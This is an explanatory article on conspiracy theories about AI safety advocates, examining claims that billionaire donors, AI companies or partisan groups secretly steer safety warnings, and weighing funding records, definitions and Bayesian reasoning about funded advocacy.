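# Conspiracy theories about AI safety advocates: claims of billionaire control and brain implants

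## The accusations and what makes one a conspiracy theory

AI safety advocates are people and groups who publicly warn that advanced artificial intelligence could do severe harm, and who call for research, rules or a slowdown to prevent it. Their gravest worry is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its own future. Conspiracy theories about these advocates claim that the warnings are a front, and that someone powerful, such as a billionaire, an AI company or a foreign government, is secretly behind them and means harm. A few of the theories even involve chips in people's heads.

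The main groups do different jobs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, has argued for many years that nobody knows how to build a superhuman AI safely, and it now wants an international halt. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024, *Views on AI aren't binary*). METR works with AI companies to test their models for dangerous abilities. PauseAI organises protests, and ControlAI lobbies legislators.

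Much of the money for AI safety work comes from donors in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. Critics often treat EA and AI safety advocates as the same group. Bristow and colleagues call this a stereotype, and the AI safety coalition has grown wider than EA. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders joined FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI.

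### Four kinds of accusation

In the donor version, rich people pay for the warnings and the advocates say what their funders want. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes Twitter accounts that accused people who warn about AI of running a "bought-and-paid-for influence campaign". David Sacks, the investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI, has made a version of the charge. Johnston sides with the advocates but grants that many well-funded groups are working hard to get their message to the public. The funding is real, and the accusers infer from it that donors control what the advocates say.

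Other accusers say that the AI companies stage the warnings. Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, contends that technology industrialists talk of a rogue AI apocalypse to conceal reactionary aims. Maria Zeee, a broadcaster on the conspiracist right, alleges a calculated strategy to restrict the public's access to advanced AI while developers expand their own surveillance. Natural News' *Maria Zeee on the AI Safety Scam* (2026) carried her claim under a headline that named Bill Gates. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supports the safety cause, sorts the supposed motives in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Some people think the companies are advertising, since an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. Others think they want to distract the press from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular story, by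 Alexander's account, is regulatory capture, where firms shape the rules meant to restrain them, for instance to keep out smaller rivals. Alexander replies that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, which anyone can check against dated statements.

The third accusation is mind control. In Natural News' *Exposing the AI Doom Psyop* (2026), Mike Adams, who runs the website, described METR and the AI company Anthropic as people "Who Want to Control Your Brain". "Psyop", short for psychological operation, is a military term for influencing what a population believes. But the goal Adams goes on to attribute to them is regulatory capture of AI before the public can get hold of it, so the brain in his headline seems to be a figure of speech. METR tests AI models, Anthropic sells them, and neither makes implants. Adams also has a stake in the matter, because his site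 promotes its own AI service, BrightAnswers.ai.

Stories about literal brain implants tend to be about technology owners rather than safety advocates. Komando (2026), in *Musk wants a chip in your skull*, says that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Peter Thiel have a plan for the inside of readers' heads. Musk does own Neuralink, which makes brain implants, but Komando does not present the implants as the secret purpose of safety campaigning. The philosopher Émile Torres comes closer to connecting implants with AI safety. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many people who want "aligned" superintelligence, meaning one that pursues its makers' goals, want it so that they can merge with machines and upload their minds. Torres is criticising an ideology, and says that many of its holders state it explicitly.

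A final group of accusers sees a foreign or partisan power at work. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from Foundation for Freedom Online, makes the partisan accusation. The foundation campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, and it sees the same "partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" in AI safety. It points to METR's work with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the foundation says gets more than half its funding from the US federal government. On the foreign side, President Donald Trump called warnings about rogue AI a "hoax" and efforts to restrict AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China. He offered no evidence of a plot, as the conspiracy researcher Benjamin Dow observes in The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip*.

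### What the term means

Dow, who teaches at Southern Methodist University's business school in Texas, published that article in November 2026 because he thought the AI debate was picking up the conspiratorial habits of the Covid-19 years. He defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation that attributes an event or set of circumstances to a secret plot by powerful actors with malevolent ends. Zhao, the psychologist Jan-Willem van Prooijen and colleagues use nearly the same definition in *Suspicious of AI?* (2025), in which malicious groups plot behind the scenes and deliberately cause important social events or developments.

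A conspiracy theory has five elements. The theorist connects events into a pattern and believes that the pattern was intended, that a group is behind it, that the group means harm, and that it operates in secret. Researchers at the University of Oslo use a stricter definition, in which the conspirators also control the official story and have begun a cover-up by fabricating or removing evidence or by pressuring the people who hold it.

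Dow's definition doesn't require a conspiracy theory to be false. He says that organisations do coordinate in secret, conceal damaging information and mislead the public. The European Center for Populism Studies' glossary entry *Conspiracy Theory* uses the term only when other explanations are more probable. That is close to everyday usage but awkward for an inquiry, which would have to find out whether donors control METR before it could classify the claim that they do. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) counts any small group working in secret towards a shared goal as a conspiracy, and gives the African National Congress's long fight against apartheid as a noble example. Dow's definition falls between these two because it requires harmful aims but leaves open whether the theory is true.

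Dow uses jobs as an example of where he draws the line. He considers it reasonable to suspect AI companies of withholding information or serving themselves. Believing that they are building AI to destroy jobs, so that citizens come to depend on a universal basic income, goes much further. People who believe this take a real worry about unemployment as proof of a plot, and the plot as the only explanation of why AI exists.

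The same distinction applies to the accusations against advocates. Adams's claim of a "coordinated, funded, and carefully timed psychological operation" is a conspiracy theory by any definition. The Foundation for Freedom Online's accusation is harder to classify. The details it gives are people's former jobs, opinions and institutional partners, all of which a reader can look up. But the accusation itself depends on the word "ostensibly", which implies that these careers serve a concealed purpose.

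### Stakes, publicity and mistakes

A conflict of interest is a stake, usually financial, that could bias what someone says, whether or not it does. It can exist without secrecy or ill will. Bristow and colleagues describe the dispute between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who study future catastrophe. They record the complaint that the catastrophe side has failed to deal with significant conflicts of interest, including among political advisers who try to shape legislation. A grant record can establish such a conflict and give a critic reason to investigate further, but showing that a donor controls a group also requires some evidence that the group said something, or stopped saying it, because the donor wanted it to.

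People also mistake coordination for a plot. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic with a warning about AI, in a thread that had drawn 173 million views by the time Johnston wrote about it later that month. Torres, in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), saw what "appears to be a coordinated effort" to publicise it. Even if Torres is right, helping a public statement to find readers is an open purpose, not a hidden harmful one. Press officers routinely arrange interviews around resignations and book launches, and they seldom tell the reader. Astroturfing, which is paid or organised campaigning made to look like spontaneous public feeling, is closer to a plot because the organisers depend on nobody knowing about their role.

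The same standard should apply to the advocates' allies. Johnston says the backlash against AI safety is "a concerted messaging campaign", driven largely by figures close to the AI industry and its political groups. That may well be true, but many accounts can make the same argument in the same week without coordinating, because they share an interest or are responding to the same news story.

Some writers move from criticizing ideas to alleging a conspiracy within a single sentence. Stewartson's *Anti-Humanism* (2026), which attacks from the left, lists effective altruism, transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits) and dictator worship among movements that have joined "organically and through strategic coordination" to subordinate people. Joining "organically" is a claim about ideas, which one can test by reading what the movements' members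 wrote, while "strategic coordination" would require meetings, messages or payments.

Sometimes a critic or an advocate is simply wrong. When FLI published its 2023 letter, some researchers objected that it put speculative risks ahead of harms the industry was already causing. That objection is about priorities and evidence, and it could be right even if nobody is lying.

### Suspect as a class, or one at a time

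Philosophers have long disputed whether one may dismiss a conspiracy theory simply because it is one. Joel Buenting and Jason Taylor named the two positions in 2010 (quoted in Dentith and Tsapos). Generalists hold that one can assess the rationality of conspiracy theories without considering particular ones, and that conspiratorial thinking is irrational as such. Particularists disagree, holding that each theory should be judged on its own evidence. Dentith (2022) lists Brian Keeley, Charles Pigden, Kurtis Hagen and Lee Basham as fellow particularists, and Quassim Cassam, Keith Harris and Giulia Napolitano as arguing that something is wrong with conspiracy theories more generally.

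Particularists cite historical cases such as the Watergate scandal, which was a secret plot by powerful men. A rule of dismissing such claims without examining them would have protected the plotters. In *Conspiracy Theory Particularism, Both Moral and Epistemic, Versus Generalism*, Basham complains that generalism "tells us what to think before we've thought about it".

Boudry and Napolitano (2023) consider this victory too easy. If a conspiracy theory is any hypothesis about two or more people plotting in secret, then generalism is obviously false and particularism trivially true, and they say no philosopher has ever been a generalist in that sense. Thorpe and Kallestrup, in *Genuine Generalism*, agree that the current dispute is merely verbal, with each side correct about what it means by the term, and then try to revive a more substantive version of it. Newer generalists therefore make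 narrower claims. Noordhof (2025), in *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories*, identifies four features that count against any conspiracy theory that has them. Harris targets theories that contradict the recognised authorities. Dentith (2026) and fellow speakers replied to Harris at a conference that such positions are either too weak to justify dismissing anything or too strong to be correct.

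Patrick Stokes takes a middle position that fits the AI case fairly well. In *Conspiracy Theory and the Perils of Pure Particularism* he accepts that strict generalism fails. But he argues that conspiracy theorising is also a social practice with a history and a set of favourite explanations, and that this history can give a person good, though not conclusive, reasons to reject some claims. The globalist elite and the controlled brain are two of those favourite explanations. A charge that names a grant, a date and a changed policy is different, and it deserves a hearing that Adams's headline does not.

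### How to test a particular accusation

Some accusations need checking whichever camp one joins. Dentith (2023), in *Some Conspiracy Theories*, asks whether the camps are incompatible at all, given how much they may share. The camps share three tests, though the first comes with a caveat.

The first test is falsifiability, or whether any observation could count against the theory. "A donor made this group reverse its position on this bill" passes easily, because one can look up the group's position before and after the money arrived. "They want to control your brain" does not pass until somebody says what that control would involve. Keeley pointed out in 1999 that conspirators, unlike atoms, try to mislead the people investigating them, so some evidence would be missing even if the plot were real. He sees a problem when the believer has to distrust more and more people and institutions to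 maintain the theory.

Next comes the number of people who must keep silent. If each person in on a secret has a probability $p$ of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, then $N$ people keep it for $t$ years with probability

$$(1-p)^{Nt}$$

Suppose each person's chance $p$ of revealing the secret in a year is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration. Ten people would then have about a 90% chance of keeping it for the year, and a thousand people would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance. Johnston reports that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories endorsed the idea of "pacing" frontier AI development, so a theory that all of them were knowingly pretending is very implausible.

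But $N$ counts only the people who know about the plot, and most participants don't have to know. If four or five donors steered a thousand sincere researchers, only a handful of people would have to keep quiet, so the arithmetic is weak evidence against the donor story. This makes the donor story harder to refute than the staging story, at least in its cruder forms. Refuting it requires records of what the donors asked for and what the groups did.

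The last test is how the believer treats contrary evidence. Suppose a safety group publicly attacks the company that supposedly controls it. A reasonable believer would become less sure of the theory. If someone instead replies that the attack is cover, and that the absence of any documents shows how good the cover is, then no fact could count against the theory. Dow and the glossary of the European Center for Populism Studies both single out this reasoning, and it is better evidence of a bad theory than the mention of a plot.

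### The label as a way of not answering

Calling something a conspiracy theory can be a lazy way to win an argument. A person who asks who pays for METR, or why an AI company supports a rule that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow, has asked a fair question with a checkable answer. An advocate who replies "conspiracy theory" likens that person to flat-earthers and leaves the question unanswered. Alexander's essay engages with the evidence, but it also calls all the stories about company motives "clearly false", and a reader could easily apply that verdict to the milder claim that a warning can be both sincere and commercially convenient. Bristow and colleagues treat the corporate value of talk about existential risk as a real complication in the debate, without alleging a plot.

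Critics also apply the label to the advocates. Genetic Literacy Project's *The fear that AI machines will soon be smarter than humans* (2025), which reprints part of a magazine feature, likens the expectation of artificial general intelligence (a machine that can do almost anything a person can) to "many pervasive conspiracy theories". This is a misuse of the term on Dow's definition, because a forecast about technology involves no plotters. Critics can argue against the forecast only by arguing about the technology.

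Stokes adds the moral consideration that conspiracy accusations do harm of their own, since saying that a named person secretly serves a harmful plot means calling that person a liar and worse. In his more recent essay, *There’s more to conspiracy theories than meets the eye* (2026), he starts from the fact that conspiracies do happen and asks how people should react to theories about them when rejecting them all is not enough.

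### Why AI attracts these stories

New technologies have drawn such stories for centuries. In RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023), a newspaper commentary, Dow cites medieval metalworkers, whom people took for agents of the ruling class or of the supernatural, and the false claim that 5G masts spread Covid-19, after which people in Britain attacked the masts. He attributes the appeal of these stories to three needs he considers universal: to make sense of uncertainty, to feel secure and in control, and to belong. He thinks AI stirs all three.

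Uncertainty is the easiest to see. Nobody can say how fast AI will improve or which occupations it will change, and the people building the most advanced systems disagree sharply. Dow adds that the advocates' own warnings of catastrophe increase the uncertainty. A person who hears that experts fear extinction, and cannot judge the argument, may find it a relief to believe that someone is paying the experts to say so.

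A few companies are making decisions that could affect everyone's working life, and most people have no say in them. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 300 people and found that those who felt AI made important parts of their lives uncontrollable also agreed more with conspiracy theories about AI, with a correlation of 0.54. Perceived threat to society had a slightly stronger correlation, at 0.63. When the researchers tested the possible explanations together in one statistical model, only perceived threat to society consistently helped explain why people who think AI is autonomous, or at odds with human interests, hold such beliefs. Lack of control played a small part, and only for autonomy. The conspiracy theories in the survey were about AI and its owners, not the people who warn of it, so the findings apply to AI safety advocates only by analogy.

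Belonging has the weakest support. The AI debate does give people sides to join, and "doomer", a mostly hostile name for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity, labels the other side. Johnston notes that the White House shared a Pentagon account's line that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism", which invites people to pick a side. But *Vulnerable narcissism is linked to conspiracy beliefs* (Setionago, 2026) reports research in which people high in vulnerable narcissism, a self-absorption that goes with insecurity, endorsed conspiracy theories more. A private wish to feel different from others helped to explain the link, while a need to belong did not. That result concerns one personality trait and conspiracy theories in general, but it suggests that part of the attraction may be the feeling of having seen through a warning that millions of other people believe.

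## Funding records and the claim that donors control the warnings

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was paying for AI advisers across Washington. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the report for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The grantmaker funded more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had one of these fellows working with him. A fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI. The practice was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits cover the salaries of people working in Congress and the federal government, but many of Politico's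 sources called it a conflict of interest.

Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would bind the companies now. The AI researcher Deborah Raji objected particularly to licensing, because only a few large firms could cope with it, and those firms were in Open Philanthropy's network. The New American, a right-wing magazine that retold the story, also printed a response from Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine. He said that a separate organisation, Horizon, ran the fellowship, and denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He conceded that Horizon's founders had started the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy.

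The payments and placements are documented. Lazzaro calls the influence covert but gives no example of a fellow changing a bill because the donor wanted it changed.

### From one grantmaker to an "industrial complex"

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, widened the accusation from one grantmaker to a whole field. In her 2023 year-end review for Techdirt, she calculated that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. She later mapped hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to a few men: Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, and Sam Bankman-Fried of the failed crypto exchange FTX. She concluded that the field is "a top down" movement with no grassroots.

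In November 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, used her research to make a political accusation. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported his post on X, in which he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with a billion dollars behind it. He cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

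That's a weak inference. China and the United States differ in many ways besides philanthropy, including how freely newspapers can criticise a technology the government favours. Better evidence would be a fall in American trust after the money was spent, or a steeper fall where campaigns ran. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes in defence of effective altruism, made a simpler objection to Roytburg: the public mostly worries about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which these donors don't pay people to talk about. Until recently the donors hardly addressed the public, so campaigning on social video is a change of strategy. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, which produced trained people for AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the government.

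Sacks has a stake too, as a venture capitalist who favours light regulation, and his side also has rich donors. *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a political fund with $100 million to spend on AI-friendly politicians. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and its position on regulation matches Sacks's. This doesn't make him wrong about the other side's money, but anyone who thinks billionaire funding discredits a message would have to reject the messages of both sides.

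### How the total reached a billion dollars

Weiss-Blatt showed her arithmetic in a post on X, preserved on a bookmark page called *Test Information Space*. She started with two totals, $500 million and $883 million, neither of which included $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Adding the FLI money gives $1.165 billion or $1.548 billion, which she rounded down to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. "Over $1 billion" is therefore a cautious statement of the total, but there is a problem with what she included in it.

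The $500 million consists of grants that funders made for work on existential risk, according to their websites and two public donation databases. It excludes work on fairness, privacy, jobs and disinformation. The $665 million went to a single group, FLI. It dates to 2021, when Buterin gave FLI a large quantity of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute* says FLI eventually sold the tokens for around $500 million. Buterin had expected FLI to raise no more than $10 million to $25 million from them before the price fell.

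FLI has not spent anything like that on its own campaigns. In Future of Life Institute's *2024 FLI Audited Financials*, total spending for the year comes to $17.4 million, of which $7.3 million went on its grants programme. At that rate $665 million would last 38 years, although any affiliated organisation could be spending as well. (Weiss-Blatt's 2023 article had named Elon Musk as the source of nearly 90% of FLI's funds, which can't be true of its funds as a whole if Buterin's gift was that large.)

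Some money may also be counted twice, because the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the funders in Weiss-Blatt's count, collects money from other donors and passes it on. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, warns of this overlap in its own tables. The double-counted amount is probably small compared with a billion dollars.

The remaining claim, that effective altruist donors have given or set aside more than a billion dollars to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, is about right, though the figure is now too low. The money paid for laboratory research, university posts and computing time as well as advocacy, and a large part of it remained in one institute's accounts. Sacks claims that the billion bought propaganda, but neither he nor Weiss-Blatt has given the spending breakdown needed to support that.

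The claimed total has kept growing. In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, published *The $43 Billion Machine*, which adds $5.9 billion already spent to $37.8 billion in pledges, mainly from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. The $5.9 billion includes $3.9 billion in Coefficient Giving's grants to every cause it supports. Coefficient is a large funder of farm animal welfare and global health, so the total counts spending on things like malaria nets. An older outside tally, repeated in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, found that about $336 million of the grantmaker's $2.8 billion, or 12%, went to AI safety.

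The summary of the Bull Moose Project's report puts political donations at $611 million, nearly all of it to Democrats, which would be a serious partisan tilt if the count is sound. The group's press release went further, describing the entire $6 billion as spending "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a later New York Post passage that presents the figures as an example of "doomers" spending a fortune.

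### What the donors gave, and to whom

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor, and it publishes its totals. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The organisation expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, so its grants in that one year would match the lifetime total that alarmed Sacks. The 2025 figure is about a third of what it gave to all causes, which Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts at over $1 billion.

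The largest grants that Coefficient names are for research. Resolution, a new organisation under the scientist Geoffrey Irving, got $160 million to work on keeping AI systems aligned with their makers' goals. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of an AI that might be working against its users, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, is to get $68 million over three years. People at these organisations sometimes issue warnings, but these grants would be a very odd choice for a donor who mainly wanted to frighten the public.

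Tallinn reports his giving every year. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* lists $22 million of grants, and *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* lists $51 million. Both totals exceeded his public pledge to give 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, Ethereum's currency. In 2024, the pledge came to $42 million. The formula set how much he had to give before anyone knew what the recipients would conclude, but it did not determine which recipients he would choose.

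The FTX Future Fund paid for AI safety work before FTX collapsed in 2022. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March. He was in no position to fund a campaign in late 2025, when Sacks made his accusation.

Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried also invested in Anthropic in its early years. Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. This is a real conflict of interest, but it counts against Sacks's theory, because a shareholder in an AI company loses money if the public turns against AI.

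### Humans First

In 2026, Jordan Schachtel extended the claim of donor control to Humans First, which describes itself as a nonpartisan movement for giving ordinary people a say over AI and has courted conservatives. In *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in his newsletter The Dossier, he reported that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal had incorporated the group in California while working at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and that the group's website didn't mention them. Its public co-founder was Joe Allen, a correspondent on Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme. Schachtel concluded that the group was a "censorship vehicle" for the effective altruist left.

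Sacks shared an article by Schachtel making the same case and called the group a "censorship power play". Geoffrey Miller, a member of Humans First, replied that he was angry at the misrepresentation. Miller is an effective altruist and a political conservative, so at least one of the group's conservatives was not pretending to be one. But he said he had no time for a detailed rebuttal, and he did not address who had founded or funded the group.

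If Schachtel is right about the incorporation papers and the website, he has found a real fault. A group that presents itself as a popular movement should name the professionals who started it, because leaving them out is how astroturfing begins. His evidence for donor control is much weaker. He points out that the Center for AI Safety has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. But Coefficient gave the center a $1.87 million "exit grant" in October 2023, meant to cover about a year of operations, according to the copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*. Humans First appeared more than two years later. Schachtel identifies no grant from Coefficient to Humans First and quotes nobody in the group asking for censorship.

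Schachtel also weakens his own case by conceding that the organisers didn't build the views of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck but "harvested them." Both men had signed the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, and Schachtel allows that their suspicion of AI may well be genuine. A coalition of people who already agree is ordinary politics, even when someone else arranges their meetings. Humans First could settle most of the remaining argument by publishing a list of its donors.

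### MIRI and Jeffrey Epstein

MIRI has faced questions about tainted money because of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to soliciting prostitution and procuring a minor for it. In 2009 Epstein gave $50,000 to an open-source project whose fiscal sponsor was MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. As fiscal sponsor, MIRI lent the project its charitable status so that donors could give tax-free. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, says that nobody at the institute noticed Epstein's name.

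Epstein approached MIRI in 2016. In 2019, Rob Bensinger of MIRI said that it had "decided against pursuing the option". Emails in the US Justice Department's release of Epstein files suggest more contact than his statement implies. Yudkowsky corresponded with Epstein and told him that Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, knew who Epstein was. Yudkowsky has since said that he tried to explain the alignment problem to Epstein, without much success. He also said that colleagues recall an offer of $300,000, and that MIRI looked into Epstein and turned the money down. He was writing partly from memory, and he said that MIRI had not approved or carefully checked his account.

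On this evidence, Epstein paid for none of MIRI's own work, and he could hardly have controlled a group that refused his money. One can still think MIRI should never have had the conversation, which took place eight years after his conviction.

### Selection, steering and dictation

A grant can mean that the donor picked people who already agreed with him (selection), shifted a group's attention towards what interests him (steering), or told it what to conclude (dictation). Accusers often prove only selection but claim dictation, so it helps to ask what evidence each would leave.

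If donors chose people who were already worried about AI rather than telling them what to say, there should be dated warnings from before the funding, and there are many. MIRI began in 2000 as an effort to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, recounts that MIRI turned to the dangers in 2005, after its staff came to think that such a machine could wipe out humanity. (Campos runs an AI safety nonprofit.) Open Philanthropy did not make AI safety a priority until 2016.

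Some of the best evidence for selection comes from Weiss-Blatt. Her Techdirt piece *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* collects old forum posts in which prominent effective altruists discussed keeping AI out of their publicity because malaria nets made a better first impression. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of the movement mattered to him mainly for bringing people into "the actual plot". Scott Alexander wrote in 2015 that supporters "should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". These posts are embarrassing, and a newcomer who gave money for bed nets could fairly feel misled. Weiss-Blatt infers that the founders planned the deception from the first day, but the posts don't establish that, since the people writing them were arguing about it on open forums and some of them objected. The posts also show people privately worrying about AI when the worry was a liability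 with the public, before the big AI grants, and when nobody was paying them to believe it.

Amuse on X's *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It* is hostile to the whole field, but it makes a better case than most that funders exert control by choosing whom to fund. It argues that a funder "never has to edit a sentence" because it learns what applicants think before it pays them. Its example is the Tarbell Center, which pays the salaries of journalists covering AI. The center's fellows have worked at Bloomberg, *Time*, the *Guardian* and NBC News, some for as long as two years, according to The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, and much of its money comes from Coefficient. The newsletter's writer, who thinks AI is an industrial revolution and not an apocalypse, applied for a grant to see what would happen. One refusal would prove little, since most grant applications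 are refused. If twenty equally good reporters applied, ten worried about AI and ten not, and the center took only the worried ones, that would be strong evidence that it selects applicants for their views.

Steering is harder to detect, because the group may sincerely agree with every step. It shows up as work that moves towards the donor's interests after the grant. Coefficient says quite openly that its staff encourage groups to come back with bigger plans and help create organisations they think ought to exist. One of its teams concentrates on what to do if AI transforms the world within the next few years, so a researcher who shares that expectation has an extra team to approach for funding. Tallinn's published priorities include speed limits for AI, off-switches and liability laws, and a group short of money could tailor its work to them.

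Donors can also steer work through what they won't fund. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, the grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser tried to correct misconceptions about what Open Philanthropy's AI team funds, and noted that it declines the great majority of what it sees. A commenter noticed that he hadn't said whether Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, was closed to right-of-centre policy work. The comment doesn't show that it was, but if so, conservatives would have a real grievance, and the question would be easy to answer.

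None of the accusations above comes with evidence that a funder dictated a group's warnings, such as an email, a contract clause, a suppressed report, or a conclusion that changed after a payment. Some evidence points the other way. Buterin, the source of FLI's fortune, no longer considers himself close to the institute. He objects that it moved from a broad concern with existential risk to cultural and political campaigning about AI, and he thinks the safeguards it proposes for AI models and biology tools are too fragile. FLI carried on despite his objections. The Center for AI Safety still warns of extinction after its exit grant. The same small set of donors has funded both groups that want to halt AI and alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are trying to build it.

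None of that rules out donors dictating what groups say. Grant databases don't record phone calls, and according to the funder bulletin, Coefficient doesn't publish all of its AI safety grants. FLI is also an unusual case, because it already had Buterin's money when he objected. A group that needs its grant renewed has more reason to listen to its donor.

### How much the funding should change a reader's mind

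Suppose a reader hears a group warn that AI is dangerous and then learns that a worried billionaire pays for it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a way to work out how much that should matter. Let $T$ mean that the danger is real and $W$ that the group issues its warning. Then

$$P(T\mid W)=\frac{P(T)\,P(W\mid T)}{P(T)\,P(W\mid T)+P(\text{not }T)\,P(W\mid \text{not }T)}$$

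All the numbers that follow are invented. Say the reader starts out 30% sure that the danger is real. Say an honest group would issue the warning with probability 0.8 if the danger were real, and with probability 0.2 if it weren't, since honest people make mistakes. After hearing the warning, the reader should believe in the danger with probability

$$\frac{0.3\times 0.8}{0.3\times 0.8+0.7\times 0.2}=\frac{0.24}{0.38}\approx 63\%$$

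If the billionaire simply funds groups that are already worried, he is as likely to fund this one if its warning is right as if it is wrong. If he backs, say, 60% of such groups in either case, the two 60% figures cancel out of the formula and the answer stays at 63%. In that case, learning about the funding gives the reader no information about AI.

If instead he pays for the conclusion, the group will issue the warning whatever the truth is. Both probabilities become 1, and the result is

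$$\frac{0.3\times 1}{0.3\times 1+0.7\times 1}=30\%$$

A bought warning is worthless as evidence, so discounting it returns the reader to the starting estimate of 30%, not to a lower one. People who say "follow the money" often wrongly treat such a warning as evidence that the danger is unreal.

Usually the reader doesn't know which kind of donor this is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the group is bought. The warning then has probability $0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.8=0.82$ if the danger is real and $0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.2=0.28$ if it isn't, and the reader's belief in the danger comes out at 56%. With a 50% chance that the group is bought, it comes out at 39%. The accusation can therefore matter a good deal, but only as far as the accuser can raise that chance, which takes evidence that donors dictate the warnings. A list of grants, however long, mostly supports the case in which the funding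 changes nothing.

The calculation covers one group, but selection misleads people more when there are many. If a donor finds the fifty worried researchers in a profession and gives each of them an office and a press officer, the public hears fifty warnings and very little from researchers who aren't worried. All fifty may be sincere, but a reader who counts them as fifty independent judgements will be far too confident. Adelstein told Roytburg that some wealthy people's agreement about a risk "isn't an argument against it". That is true, but their money affects how many voices a reader hears. Readers can correct for this by weighing the arguments and giving less weight to the number of people making them.

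### The trouble with one big funder

The critics' strongest argument is that funding is concentrated, which doesn't require a conspiracy. According to estimates in the funder bulletin, Coefficient supplied roughly three quarters of the money that the main AI safety funders gave in 2025. It usually finds grantees through its own research rather than open applications. To speed up grantmaking, it now requires approval for a typical grant from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A few dozen people who read similar things can therefore decide which ideas about AI safety get the money to hire staff.

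Groups that appear to have several backers may depend on one. In January 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in new commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). A single grant from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, the previous September was for $28.7 million over three years, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. The announcement lists Coefficient first and also names the other funders. But if FAR.AI's researchers came to think that Coefficient had the whole problem wrong, they would need some courage to publish that view.

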